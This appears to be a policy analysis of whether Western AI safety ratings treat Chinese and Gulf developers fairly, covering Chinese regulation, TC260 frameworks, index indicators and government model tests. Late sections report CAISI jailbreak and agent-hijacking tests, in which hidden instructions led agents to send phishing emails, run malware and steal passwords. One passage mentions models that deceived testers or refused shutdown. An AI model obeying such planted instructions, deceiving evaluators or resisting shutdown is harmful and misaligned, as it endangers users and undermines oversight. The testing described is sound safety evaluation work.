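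Research papers are a poor guide to what companies do, since a university can publish excellent research on biological misuse while a nearby developer releases a model without testing for it. SemiAnalysis's count is still the most useful figure on company disclosure, and in it only 3.6% of Chinese models had a published safety result. Researchers in China do study these risks, so ignorance of the subject is unlikely to explain why companies publish so little.

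Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform avoids the problem of missing documents by testing models directly. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* calls it China's first platform of this kind to focus on catastrophic risks. The platform tracks hacking, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, using risk indices that can be followed over time. Concordia AI built it because developers' own assessments aren't standardised or independently verified, and one-off tests by outsiders don't show trends.

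This platform doesn't score companies on whether they have a framework or how well it is written. It measures DeepSeek and Anthropic in the same way, so companies gain no advantage from having lawyers and policy staff who know what Western assessors want to read.

In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and reported in August that risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. These headline findings cover the field as a whole. They don't show whether Chinese models are riskier or safer than American ones, and the companies' grades elsewhere don't show this either.

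Comparing the two groups by tests is also difficult, because many of the strongest Chinese models are open and most of the leading American ones are closed. If an assessor tests each model as its developer released it, an open model gets credit for safeguards that a user could remove in an afternoon. By Tse and colleagues' reasoning, a fair comparison would test the open model after tampering and the closed one behind its filters. The Chinese models would probably look worse under those conditions. Test scores depend less on Western paperwork, but they could still favour Chinese companies if models are tested as released.

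Tests also miss much of what a framework is for. They can show that a model helps with hacking, but not whether its developer would have held it back if it had been twice as capable, who would have made that decision, or how the company protects models it hasn't released. A careless developer's model may also have a low risk index just because it can't do much. The platform complements SaferAI's rating well but would be a bad replacement for it.

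### A framework for governments

The World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator organises, published a different sort of proposal in November 2025. Yi Zeng, a panellist for the AI Safety Index, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the work, and about 40 experts from China and elsewhere contributed. According to AI Safety in China, their report warns of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control as AI approaches superintelligence, and mentions risks to human survival. An assessor using a Western index would recognise all of these risks.

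Company frameworks leave each developer to define its own thresholds and stop when it reaches one, but Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and their colleagues want countries to do this together through the United Nations. They propose agreement on which risks are unacceptable, with joint restrictions on some uses of AI; an early-warning system with shared tests; and emergency procedures that could suspend dangerous experiments or halt the deployment of a model. They object that only a small group of countries now takes part in cross-border safety tests.

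This is a reasonable objection to the current arrangements, but a poor excuse for a company not to have a framework. No UN body can yet order a developer to suspend an experiment. Even if one could, someone at the company would have to notice the danger, report it and know how to shut the experiment down. Safety frameworks ordinarily cover these steps, so the proposal, if anything, makes a company's preparations more useful.

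It's also unclear how much official support the proposal has. The regulator's role as organiser gives the experts access, but the official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI and didn't address AI safety. Concordia AI took this as a sign that experts rather than political leaders were driving the discussion of frontier risks.

### Whom do these institutions represent?

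One objection to this evidence is that Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab belong to an international community of safety researchers, so their agreement with Western assessors shows only that members of this community share the same views. There is a lot of evidence for this. Brian Tse, Concordia AI's chief executive, co-wrote *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* with Henry Papadatos, who helped develop SaferAI's approach, and with Jessica Newman and Robert Trager, who have both graded companies for the AI Safety Index. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists both Newman and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, and Tse and colleagues cite that report throughout their framework. They also developed their ideas at workshops in Paris and Shanghai.

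The same few people work on several of these projects. Zeng grades companies for the index, co-led the World Internet Conference report and co-wrote a Beijing institute's own tests for frontier risks, introduced in *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Three Chinese sources that agree with Western rubrics aren't three independent confirmations if their authors overlap and read the same papers.

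But these authors adapted the method rather than copying it. They kept capability thresholds and early warnings, but replaced safeguards based on controlling access because they found that these don't work for open models. Since they changed what fit badly, they presumably thought about the parts they kept. An idea developed elsewhere can also be useful in China. Chinese developers train their models with methods that came partly from American laboratories, and few people would call the methods unsuitable for China for that reason.

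It is less clear whether the framework represents Chinese companies. There is some evidence that it does. Z.ai took part in the open-weight version, and CAICT has advised Chinese companies to look at OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks. CAICT has also invited Chinese companies to register for a new round of safety assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. But Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI offered their framework as a model for others in July 2025, and more than a year later no major Chinese company had publicly adopted it as its own policy. If the only obstacle had been that the available examples were foreign, a Chinese one should have helped more than it did. Companies may not want to promise to stop.

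The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab has ties to regulators. The China Daily reports that one of its researchers, Wang Yingchun, wrote a commentary on the TC260 framework for the internet regulator's website, praising a shift in the government's aims from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, found that leading research laboratories contributed to that framework. The laboratories' ideas evidently do reach officials, and in September 2026 Concordia AI reported that the regulator itself had flagged loss of control and AI-enabled biological risks. CAICT's medium-low ranking from November 2025 may already be out of date.

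The Chinese government can listen to these experts without sharing their priorities. In an earlier analysis of China's AI safety association, a separate body that represents the country abroad, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that the government supported it mainly to take part in global discussions, while its immediate priority at home was innovation and economic growth. Western governments have similar priorities. The work by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI therefore shows that the usual criteria make sense to Chinese specialists who are free to change them, and that one leading company was willing to endorse most of them. This leaves open whether Chinese officials would give those criteria the same weight or want companies to publish the results.

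## Should state rules count in place of a company framework?

State rules should count when they require a developer to do what a framework would otherwise only promise. Chinese rules do this for harmful content, but so far they do very little about the severe risks that frameworks are meant to control. In the Gulf, some of the strictest external requirements on G42 come from the United States and mostly concern who can obtain advanced chips.

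### The case for counting state rules

The strongest fairness complaint is that scoring only company policies rewards American companies for volunteering to do what Chinese companies have to do. A Chinese company must satisfy regulators to launch a chatbot, and they can suspend the service if it breaks the rules, so publishing a promise to obey the law would add very little. American companies have had much more freedom, so they write policies to explain how they will use it.

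Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, found that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own. An assessor who searches their voluntary policies for safety work may therefore miss it. But the finding also counts against the companies, because a developer that does only what the rules require won't do much about a risk until a rule covers it.

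Functional equivalence is the idea that different institutions can do the same job, so a fair comparison looks at the job each one does rather than the form it takes. For example, American carmakers certify for themselves that a new model meets federal safety standards, while in the EU an authority must approve the model before it goes on sale. Someone who graded carmakers only on self-certification would wrongly conclude that cars in Europe get little safety checking.

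Someone has to find out whether a frontier AI model could cause severe harm and, if it could, strengthen its safeguards or hold it back. A ministry could do this instead of a company, and might do it better because it doesn't profit from the launch. But a rule about a different risk, however strict, doesn't replace this work.

### What a Chinese developer must do before release

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, leads their enforcement. They apply in full to services that could influence public opinion, which covers practically any general chatbot open to the Chinese public. The company has to:

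- check the sources of its training data and keep records of where the data came from
- carry out a security assessment, which includes testing the model's answers
- file its algorithm and service with the regulator, whose officials may test the model themselves
- label AI-generated content once the service is running

For the security assessment, companies rely on GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard from TC260. The standard is recommended and has no penalties of its own, but regulators refer to it when they judge whether a company has met its binding duties, as the Future of Life Institute explained to its panel. Calling it "voluntary" is therefore misleading, because a company that ignores it risks failing the assessment.

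TC260-003, an earlier version of the standard that TC260 published in 2024, shows how specific these tests are. It lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringements of people's rights, and inaccuracy in services that need to be reliable. The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and tries at least 1,000 of them on the model. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer.

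These rules are strong on harmful content. They list the harms, test for them, set a numerical pass mark, and attach a consequence to failing. Many company frameworks have nothing this measurable. A rubric that includes harmful content should give Chinese companies credit for working under these rules, whether or not their own policies repeat them. The AI Safety Index, which has an indicator for watermarks on AI-generated material, should also give them credit for labelling, because Chinese law already requires it.

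However, most of the 31 risks have little to do with mass casualties. The tests cover some dangerous requests, such as those promoting terrorism, but a refusal test measures only whether the model declines to answer, not what it could do for someone who got around its safeguards. That difference is especially important for open-weight models.

The Interim Measures also exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China. A developer could use a powerful model internally for months without going through any of these steps. The weights could be stolen or the developer could lose control of the model during that time, so a good framework has to cover internal use.

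### What the rules contain on severe risks

The Future of Life Institute found that no binding national rule explicitly addresses frontier risks, and it said the same of recommended standards. The second claim is slightly too strong, because the institute's own evidence for the panel describes a voluntary Chinese risk management standard whose appendix lists weapons development and loss of control as sources of risk. However, that standard is for assessing how well an organisation manages risk in general, and it doesn't specify which dangerous abilities a developer should test for or when to stop.

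Local rules don't make up for a missing company framework. Shenzhen requires an assessment before anyone uses a high-risk AI application, but its regulation doesn't specify which risks to assess and doesn't apply to Z.ai in Beijing or to DeepSeek and Alibaba in Zhejiang. Shanghai has drafted a standard for testing models that work with text, images, voice and video. One article of the draft lists malicious software, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication among these models' potential abilities, but a later article requires testing only for whether they can help with cyberattacks. Even if Shanghai adopts the standard, it will only be a recommendation.

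National legislation hasn't gone much further. China revised its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 to mention AI, but the newsletter AI Safety in China described the revision mainly as a policy signal that creates no new binding obligations for AI developers. The newsletter also describes it as typical of Beijing's approach of adding AI provisions to existing laws instead of passing a separate AI law. Three groups of legal scholars have proposed a separate law, but none of the proposals has legal force. The newsletter's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that the third group, from Nanjing University, published its proposal, a short "basic law", in April 2026.

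China doesn't have a state testing body that clearly makes up for the missing rules either. Its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutions. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the association does not itself test frontier models. Some of its members, including CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab, do run tests, but a voluntary test by a research institute can't stop a release.

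Officials may still privately tell companies to test for biological risks or to delay a model. The Chinese government has plenty of informal influence over large companies, and outsiders might not hear about such instructions. An assessor can't give credit for instructions that may not exist, but should be careful about claiming that no supervision takes place.

### TC260's safety governance frameworks

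Chinese authorities address severe risks most directly in TC260's AI Safety Governance Frameworks. Unlike a company's safety framework, these documents give guidance for the whole country, cover topics ranging from political content to unemployment, and contain no commitments from developers.

TC260 released version 2.0 in September 2025 with China's computer emergency response centre. The CAC guided the work, and contributors included Alibaba and Huawei. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) counts nearly thirty risks in the document. One is that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons or missiles. TC260 proposes excluding sensitive material on these subjects from training data, which Tse and colleagues also recommend for open-weight models.

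On loss of control, TC260 wants humans to keep the final decision at critical stages and recommends "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, developers should also regularly test whether their models could escape control. The summary also mentions strict control and tracing of how people use models, to keep the models out of weapons work. A company safety framework would cover much of this.

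Version 2.0 is less useful for deciding when a company should stop. It grades risks by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. Sheehan and Singer find the scheme rather high-level and bureaucratic, and expect regulators in each sector to adapt it. A developer couldn't use it to decide at what score on a biology test to hold back a model.

On 14 September 2026 TC260 released version 3.0. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a republished official notice, describes an updated list of risks and revised technical and governance measures, again prepared under the CAC's guidance. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary, reports that TC260 now treats AI agents and AI in physical machines as separate categories of risk. It recommends giving each agent its own identity and as few permissions as possible, requiring a person to approve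 high-risk actions, and withdrawing credentials from agents no longer in use.

According to the same commentary, version 3.0 also discusses models that deceived their testers or refused to shut down, and introduces five levels of risk. These additions bring it closer to AI companies' concerns about loss of control. But its list of risks also includes threats to state ideology and cultural diversity, and supply disruptions from foreign export controls. An assessor shouldn't credit a company for everything in the document just because the title includes "AI safety".

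Neither version creates binding duties. Sheehan and Singer compare version 2.0 with NIST's voluntary AI risk guidance, and the Indian news agency PTI, in ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026), describes the contents of version 3.0 as recommendations. Crediting Z.ai for these recommendations would be like crediting every American developer for NIST's guidance. Z.ai would have made a commitment only if it publicly adopted them as its own policy.

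The guidance may not stay voluntary for long. TC260 released version 1.0 in September 2024 and within four months had drafted a plan for the standards needed to implement it. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by autumn 2025. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard on grading risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn guidance into binding rules much faster than the United States does.

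This is less certain to happen for loss of control. Labelling may have moved quickly because it served the government's existing interest in controlling information. President Xi Jinping mentioned loss of control in his speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026, apparently the first time he had linked it specifically to AI. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments, cautions that this doesn't clearly show concern about models that pursue the wrong goals. Asia Society thinks regulators still care mostly about information security and political content, and expects proposals about loss of control to make little progress. It sees better prospects for cooperation against people who misuse AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks.

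### Enforcement and visibility

Chinese regulators can hurt a company much more than a bad grade can. The Future of Life Institute lists service suspension, removal from app stores, loss of licences, and fines of up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of turnover. The largest fines come from the privacy law, so a company wouldn't face them for every breach of the AI rules. Suspension is probably a bigger threat to a chatbot business than a fine.

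State rules also bind a company's domestic competitors. A developer that delays a model voluntarily may lose customers to one that doesn't, but a regulator can make both wait. This is an advantage over company frameworks, especially for expensive precautions, but it depends on the regulator being willing to use its power. Sheehan and Singer judge that Beijing currently gives more weight to developing AI than to its risks.

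Outsiders can see only part of how the system works. The CAC publishes lists of the algorithms and generative AI services that have completed filing, so anyone can check that a company went through the process. The lists don't include the security assessments or their results, so a reader can't tell whether a model passed easily or whether officials asked about anything beyond content. Labels are easier to check, since an assessor can use the service and look for them.

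American frameworks have a similar problem, because few people can check whether a company keeps its published promises. The Future of Life Institute says it can't independently verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are true. It would be unfair to accept an unverified promise from Anthropic while demanding proof that Alibaba obeys the law.

The visibility objection is therefore only partly convincing. A published law that clearly applies to a company should be enough if the rubric scores what companies have committed to do, but if it scores what they do, assessors need evidence of compliance from every company. Chinese companies currently gain little from this argument on severe risks, because there is no law on those risks for an assessor to read.

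### American promises and American laws

Recent changes to American frameworks are the best argument for taking state rules more seriously. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute criticised four companies for retreating from promises to pause. Anthropic now commits only to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor behaves differently. One panellist concluded that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also retreated.

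At least one of these changes predates 2026, since OpenAI's current framework dates from April 2025. The companies also argue, reasonably, that if a careful developer stops while a careless one continues, the world may be no safer and the careful one loses its influence. But every company can use this argument, and a promise that depends on what competitors do is much weaker when no company has promised to stop first.

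In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had also said he would support a pause. But they wanted leading companies in several countries, including China, to stop together on terms everyone could verify. They didn't define what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide. An American framework with a pause clause may therefore offer less protection than it seemed to when assessors first made such clauses a criterion.

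A Chinese company can't withdraw from the Interim Measures as it could from a voluntary promise, so its legal duties are more credible in that respect. But they can't replace the missing pause clauses, because the Interim Measures don't require a pause over biological weapons or loss of control either.

American companies also have legal duties beyond their own policies. New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's Senate Bill 53. All three define catastrophic risk as death or serious injury to more than fifty people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A large developer that deploys a new frontier model must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and any role outsiders played. Illinois also requires independent audits.

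These laws make the comparison with China harder because an American developer meets much of its legal duty by publishing documents that assessors can score, while a Chinese developer meets its duty through a filing they can't see. Even if the two laws were equally effective, the American company would get more credit. This is a real bias in rubrics based only on company documents, although so far it hasn't lowered Chinese companies' scores on severe risks by much.

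The EU's AI Act could also impose binding duties, since it can apply to a foreign developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. Companies that sign its Code of Practice must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For a sufficiently powerful Chinese model released in the EU, the binding rules that best match a safety framework might therefore be the EU's rather than China's.

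Governments can also intervene without any framework. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 within days of its public release, citing national security, and similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. A score for Anthropic's framework would not have reflected this power. Governments can hold back US companies' models, as well as Chinese ones, in ways the rubrics don't record.

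### G42 and the Gulf

G42 has a framework, so the argument that state rules can replace one doesn't apply to it in the same way. The UAE has governed AI mainly through strategies and non-binding principles, and has nothing comparable to China's filing system for chatbots. G42 is also unusually close to the UAE government. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the country's national security adviser and a brother of its president, and Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, owns part of the company.

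G42's closeness to the UAE government could help or hurt safety. The government could probably stop a G42 project quickly if it wanted to. But it also has a strong interest in G42's success, so it isn't a very independent check. G42's promise to share information with the government would be a stronger safeguard if the people receiving it had less to gain from the launch.

More independent pressure comes from the United States. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined its board. The companies also signed a binding agreement on developing and deploying AI securely and responsibly, with assurances to the American and Emirati governments. Most public information about the agreement comes from the companies, so an outsider can't easily tell which duties would apply to a dangerous G42 model.

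Export licences add a second set of duties. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements. The US government can refuse later licences if it isn't satisfied, which gives a company that wants to train advanced models a strong reason to comply.

A framework score doesn't include these duties unless G42 describes them in its framework. Compliance with them could be good evidence on security, where SaferAI found that G42 had ambitious targets but little proof that its measures would be enough. If a data centre passed an American inspection, that would be more reassuring than another written commitment. But the duties exist mainly to keep advanced chips away from China and other unauthorised users, and meeting them doesn't show whether G42 has tested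 if a model could help someone make biological weapons.

Humain received the same kind of licence as G42 but has no known safety framework. If licence conditions could replace a framework, the two companies would deserve much the same credit. It's more sensible to give each company some credit for secure data centres, if it can show that it meets the conditions, and to judge the rest of its safety work separately.

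### When a state duty should earn credit

A state duty should earn credit on a criterion if it meets four conditions:

- **Same risk:** it addresses the risk that the criterion is about. A test for banned political content earns nothing on biological weapons.
- **Binding:** the developer faces a real consequence for ignoring it. A recommended standard can qualify if regulators use it to enforce a law, as they do with GB/T 45654-2025.
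- **Applies to this developer:** it covers the company and the stage of work in question. A rule for public services doesn't cover a model that the company uses only internally.
- **Checkable:** outsiders can read the duty and confirm that it applies, and have at least as much evidence of compliance as they would accept for a company's own promise.

The table applies these conditions to the main examples.

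| State duty | Risks covered | Binding? | Applies to | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese labelling rules | Deceptive AI-generated content | Yes | Providers of services in China | The labels themselves |
| Chinese filing and security assessment | Mostly harmful or banned content | Yes | Providers of public services in China | Completed filings, but not test results |
| Shenzhen's AI regulation | Unspecified high risks | Yes | Not Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba | The text of the rule |
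| TC260's Framework 3.0 | A broad range, including loss of control | No | No particular developer | The text of the guidance |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Catastrophic risks | Yes | Large frontier developers | Published frameworks and risk summaries |
| US chip licence conditions | Mainly diversion of chips | Yes | G42 and Humain | Little beyond the licences' existence |

Under this rule, Chinese companies would get credit for labelling and for much of their work on content, but almost none for catastrophic risks. That could change quickly if TC260 turned its recommendations on weapons misuse and loss of control into a standard that regulators enforced before release. A Chinese developer could then earn credit on those criteria without writing a framework of its own.

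## Do the scores penalise different approaches or missing ones?

The scores mostly penalise missing approaches, as far as anyone outside the companies can tell. A few indicators in the AI Safety Index are nearly impossible for a company in China or the Gulf to meet, but they carry too little weight to explain the low Chinese grades. These companies lose more marks for what they don't publish. US government testers found that one of Z.ai's models had some working safeguards, although Z.ai had published no test results for them. They also found that the model would help with hacking, and that it answered sensitive biology questions more readily than American models did.

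### What an unfair score would look like

Suppose a school gives native English speakers and pupils who have just moved to the country a maths test in which every question is a long story in English. Two pupils who are equally good at maths could get different marks because one reads English more slowly. A test has measurement invariance if people with the same underlying ability can expect the same score whichever group they belong to.

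The AI Safety Index would be biased if a developer in Hangzhou could expect a lower grade than a developer in San Francisco that was equally good at preventing severe harm. Three low Chinese grades don't show this, because those developers may be worse at preventing severe harm, in which case a fair index should give them lower grades.

Item response theory, a method from psychological testing, gives a way to check this for each question separately. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) uses a simple version to combine AI models' results on many benchmarks. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. A model's chance of success on a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time.

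The same formula can describe a biased indicator. Let θ be how safe a developer is and δ how hard it is to get credit on the indicator. A developer with θ equal to δ has a 50% chance of credit. If the indicator is one unit harder for a company in China with the same θ, perhaps because its regulator handles the matter in private, that company's chance falls to 27%. The two companies are equally safe, so the whole drop is measurement error.

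Nobody can run this check on the AI Safety Index yet. CAISI fitted its formula to 35 AI models and 15 benchmarks, while the index covers nine companies, only three of them Chinese. There is also no independent measure of each company's safety to compare the grades with. The next best thing is to ask why particular scores are low.

### Three causes of a low score

When a company scores badly because it hasn't done the work, the low score is correct wherever the company is based. A clear example is human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments on whether a model makes people better at causing harm. According to the Future of Life Institute, no company ran one for the flagship models in the Summer 2026 edition.

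A company may also do safety work without publishing it, for example by testing a model for biological misuse and sending the results only to a ministry. Whether a low score is then unfair depends on what the index is meant to measure. An index of public accountability should mark the company down because the public can't see the results, but an index of safety that did so would underestimate the company. That error would also violate measurement invariance if Chinese companies publish less than equally careful American ones, which is likely given the difference in disclosure laws.

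The remaining cause is a poor fit between the rubric and the company. Outsiders can see the company's safety work, but the rubric has no criterion for it or credits only a different form of it. One example is testing tampered versions of open-weight models. This poor fit is the real basis for the complaint that Western rubrics penalise different approaches.

All three causes can affect the same grade. Z.ai has no framework, it probably does some internal safety work that nobody outside has seen, and it operates under rules that the index treats mainly as background. Outsiders can't tell how much each cause contributed to a domain grade.

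### Sorting the 37 indicators

The table sorts the indicators of the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index by what each one mainly looks at, going by the institute's definitions.

| What it looks at | Number | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour | 4 | Four sets of safety benchmarks |
| Company practice | 16 | Dangerous-capability tests, outside testing before release, bug bounties, watermarks, military use, company structure and others |
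| Published documents and statements | 12 | The four framework indicators, existential safety strategy, whistleblowing policy, system prompts and others |
| Named initiatives | 5 | G7 Hiroshima Process, EU Code of Practice, Seoul Commitments, superintelligence statement, the institute's own survey |

Some of these placements are debatable. For example, the indicator for technical safety research is in the third row because it tracks whether a company publishes relevant work, but a company has to do the research before it can publish it.

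The sixteen practice indicators look fairly neutral, because a company anywhere can test for dangerous capabilities or pay people to find flaws in its models. But the institute usually learns about these practices from the company itself. Without the company's help, it can find much evidence on only about seven of the 37 indicators, which cover benchmarks, watermarks, reported incidents and military work. The index leaves out spending on protecting model weights because companies rarely disclose it, so a strong security team doesn't raise a company's score in any country.

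The five initiatives are the most obvious place to look for unfairness, and they differ a lot:

- **G7 Hiroshima Process:** companies submit disclosures about safety and governance. China, the UAE and Saudi Arabia aren't in the G7, so this is probably the least natural of the five for a Chinese or Gulf company.
- **EU Code of Practice:** a foreign company has little reason to sign unless it offers models in Europe.
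- **Seoul Commitments:** Z.ai and G42 both signed, so this one is clearly within reach.
- **The institute's survey:** Z.ai answered it. Any company can, if it is willing to.
- **Superintelligence statement:** this calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. It's an awkward thing to sign for any company trying to build very advanced AI, whatever its country.

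Of the five indicators, therefore, only the G7 and EU ones strongly favour companies from certain regions. Even with the superintelligence statement included, the effect is small. If a panellist weighted all ten Information Sharing indicators equally, going from zero to full marks on these three would add about 0.2 to a company's overall score (0.3 × 4.0 ÷ 6). That would raise Z.ai's score from 0.88 to 1.08, still below Meta's 1.32. Panellists choose their own weights, so this is only a rough estimate.

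Governance and Accountability has a subtler problem, because three of its four indicators concern whistleblowing. The index compares each company's policy with what it calls international best practice and assesses whether employees feel safe using it. Companies don't control the legal protection whistleblowers receive, but Western companies also do poorly on whistleblowing. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy, and even the leading companies score close to zero on standards for investigating complaints.

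The public policy indicator may be the clearest poor fit. It covers public statements, consultations, testimony and membership of coalitions. These are the normal ways to influence a law in Washington or Sacramento, but a Chinese company may have more influence by helping to draft a technical standard. Alibaba, for example, contributed to TC260's governance framework. A panellist could count that as policy engagement, but only if they recognised it as such.

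The index grades no Gulf companies, so we can only guess how it would affect them. G42, which has published a framework, would probably score much higher than Humain, and location alone wouldn't explain the difference.

### Recalculating the grades

If the criteria most tied to Western institutions caused the low Chinese grades, removing them should move the Chinese companies up. Two domains, Governance & Accountability and Information Sharing, contain most of these criteria, including all five initiatives. The table leaves out both domains and averages the other four, using the institute's conversion from letter grades to numbers.

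| Company | Published score | Four domains, from letters | Four domains, possible range | Current Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.25 | 2.25–2.42 | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 1.98 | 2.09–2.25 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.83 | 1.83–1.92 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | 0.93 | 1.12–1.34 | D- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.81–1.08 | C- |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.72–0.89 | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.47–0.73 | F |
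| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.27–0.54 | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.06–0.33 | F |

The order stays the same, except that Z.ai and Alibaba, which were only 0.01 apart, now tie. Anthropic loses more from the change than any Chinese company does, because those two domains were its best.

The letter grades lose a lot of information. Z.ai's six grades average 0.57, well below its published 0.88, because the institute seems to round each domain score down to a letter grade. The possible ranges correct for this by starting from the published total and allowing each missing domain any value that would produce its letter. Within these ranges, Z.ai and Alibaba could swap places, and so could xAI and DeepSeek, but Meta stays ahead of all three Chinese companies.

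However, Meta's lead depends on its framework. With Safety Frameworks also removed, Meta scores 0.67 based on the letter grades, and Z.ai and Alibaba each score 0.57, a gap too small to rank them reliably after rounding. The three leading companies still score far higher, at 1.77 or more. So a reader who thinks it is unfair to score frameworks has grounds to treat Z.ai and Alibaba as roughly level with Meta, but not with Google DeepMind.

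Z.ai and Alibaba scored higher than Meta and xAI on Current Harms, which is some evidence that Chinese companies do better when assessors look at models instead of documents. But the domain's benchmarks cover things like refusing harmful requests, honesty and fairness, not catastrophic risk, and panellists said passing them shows only "basic functionality".

The domain could even favour Chinese companies. Meta's record on children's safety, which hurt its grade, included a $375 million jury finding. A Chinese company with the same record might never face a jury or a newspaper investigation, leaving the institute with nothing to record in the grading sheet. The same lack of outside scrutiny can lower a Chinese company's grade for transparency and raise its grade for incidents.

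Removing domains also can't remove the effect of how much a company publishes. Risk Assessment is still in the recalculated average, and its panellists found little or nothing to assess for Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Someone had to test the models to find out whether those companies had done any work.

### How Chinese models behave in government tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has published the most detailed outside tests of Chinese models' safeguards. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

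The testers also tried agent hijacking, which means hiding malicious instructions in material an AI agent reads while doing a task. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than the leading American models to follow these instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

Missing documentation can't explain gaps this large. Even if DeepSeek had published an excellent framework, its models would still have failed in ways that most frameworks promise to prevent. The tests cover only ordinary safeguards, though, so they can't show whether DeepSeek privately checks for biological or loss-of-control risks.

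CAISI's July 2026 assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had more mixed results. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it, although it resisted attacks designed specifically for it less well than closed American models did. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved building a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often than the American ones.

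This is the best evidence that Z.ai's low score has more than one cause. Z.ai had published no results for safeguards or resistance to hijacking, yet GLM-5.2 did fairly well on several of the tests, so the lack of published results didn't mean Z.ai had done nothing. But the model's behaviour on exploits and biology suggests that some safeguards were missing or weak. The index based Z.ai's F in Risk Assessment on an earlier version of the model, so the comparison is only approximate.

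The results also fit the index's ranking of Z.ai somewhat above DeepSeek. CAISI judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 potentially more robust to hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it tested. Two assessments with such different methods would be unlikely to agree on this if the index measured only familiarity with Western paperwork.

CAISI's safeguard tests have a fairness problem. CAISI ran the American models with their developers' extra filters on, as ordinary customers get them, but it ran downloaded copies of the Chinese models on its own servers without any added filters. It didn't test Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own online services, which might have blocked more.

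A company that uses Z.ai's hosted service might get a safer product than CAISI's results suggest. But a criminal can download the weights, and CAISI's tests are closer to that situation. They may even overstate the models' safety in that case, because CAISI left the built-in safeguards in place. CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the models.

Refusal rates are also a flawed measure because a refusal isn't always the safer result. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models because American models' guardrails blocked its requests for help. CAISI's exploit tasks would count the same compliance as a weakness. This objection is weaker for the 30 hacking requests, which CAISI wrote to have a clearly malicious or unauthorised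 purpose.

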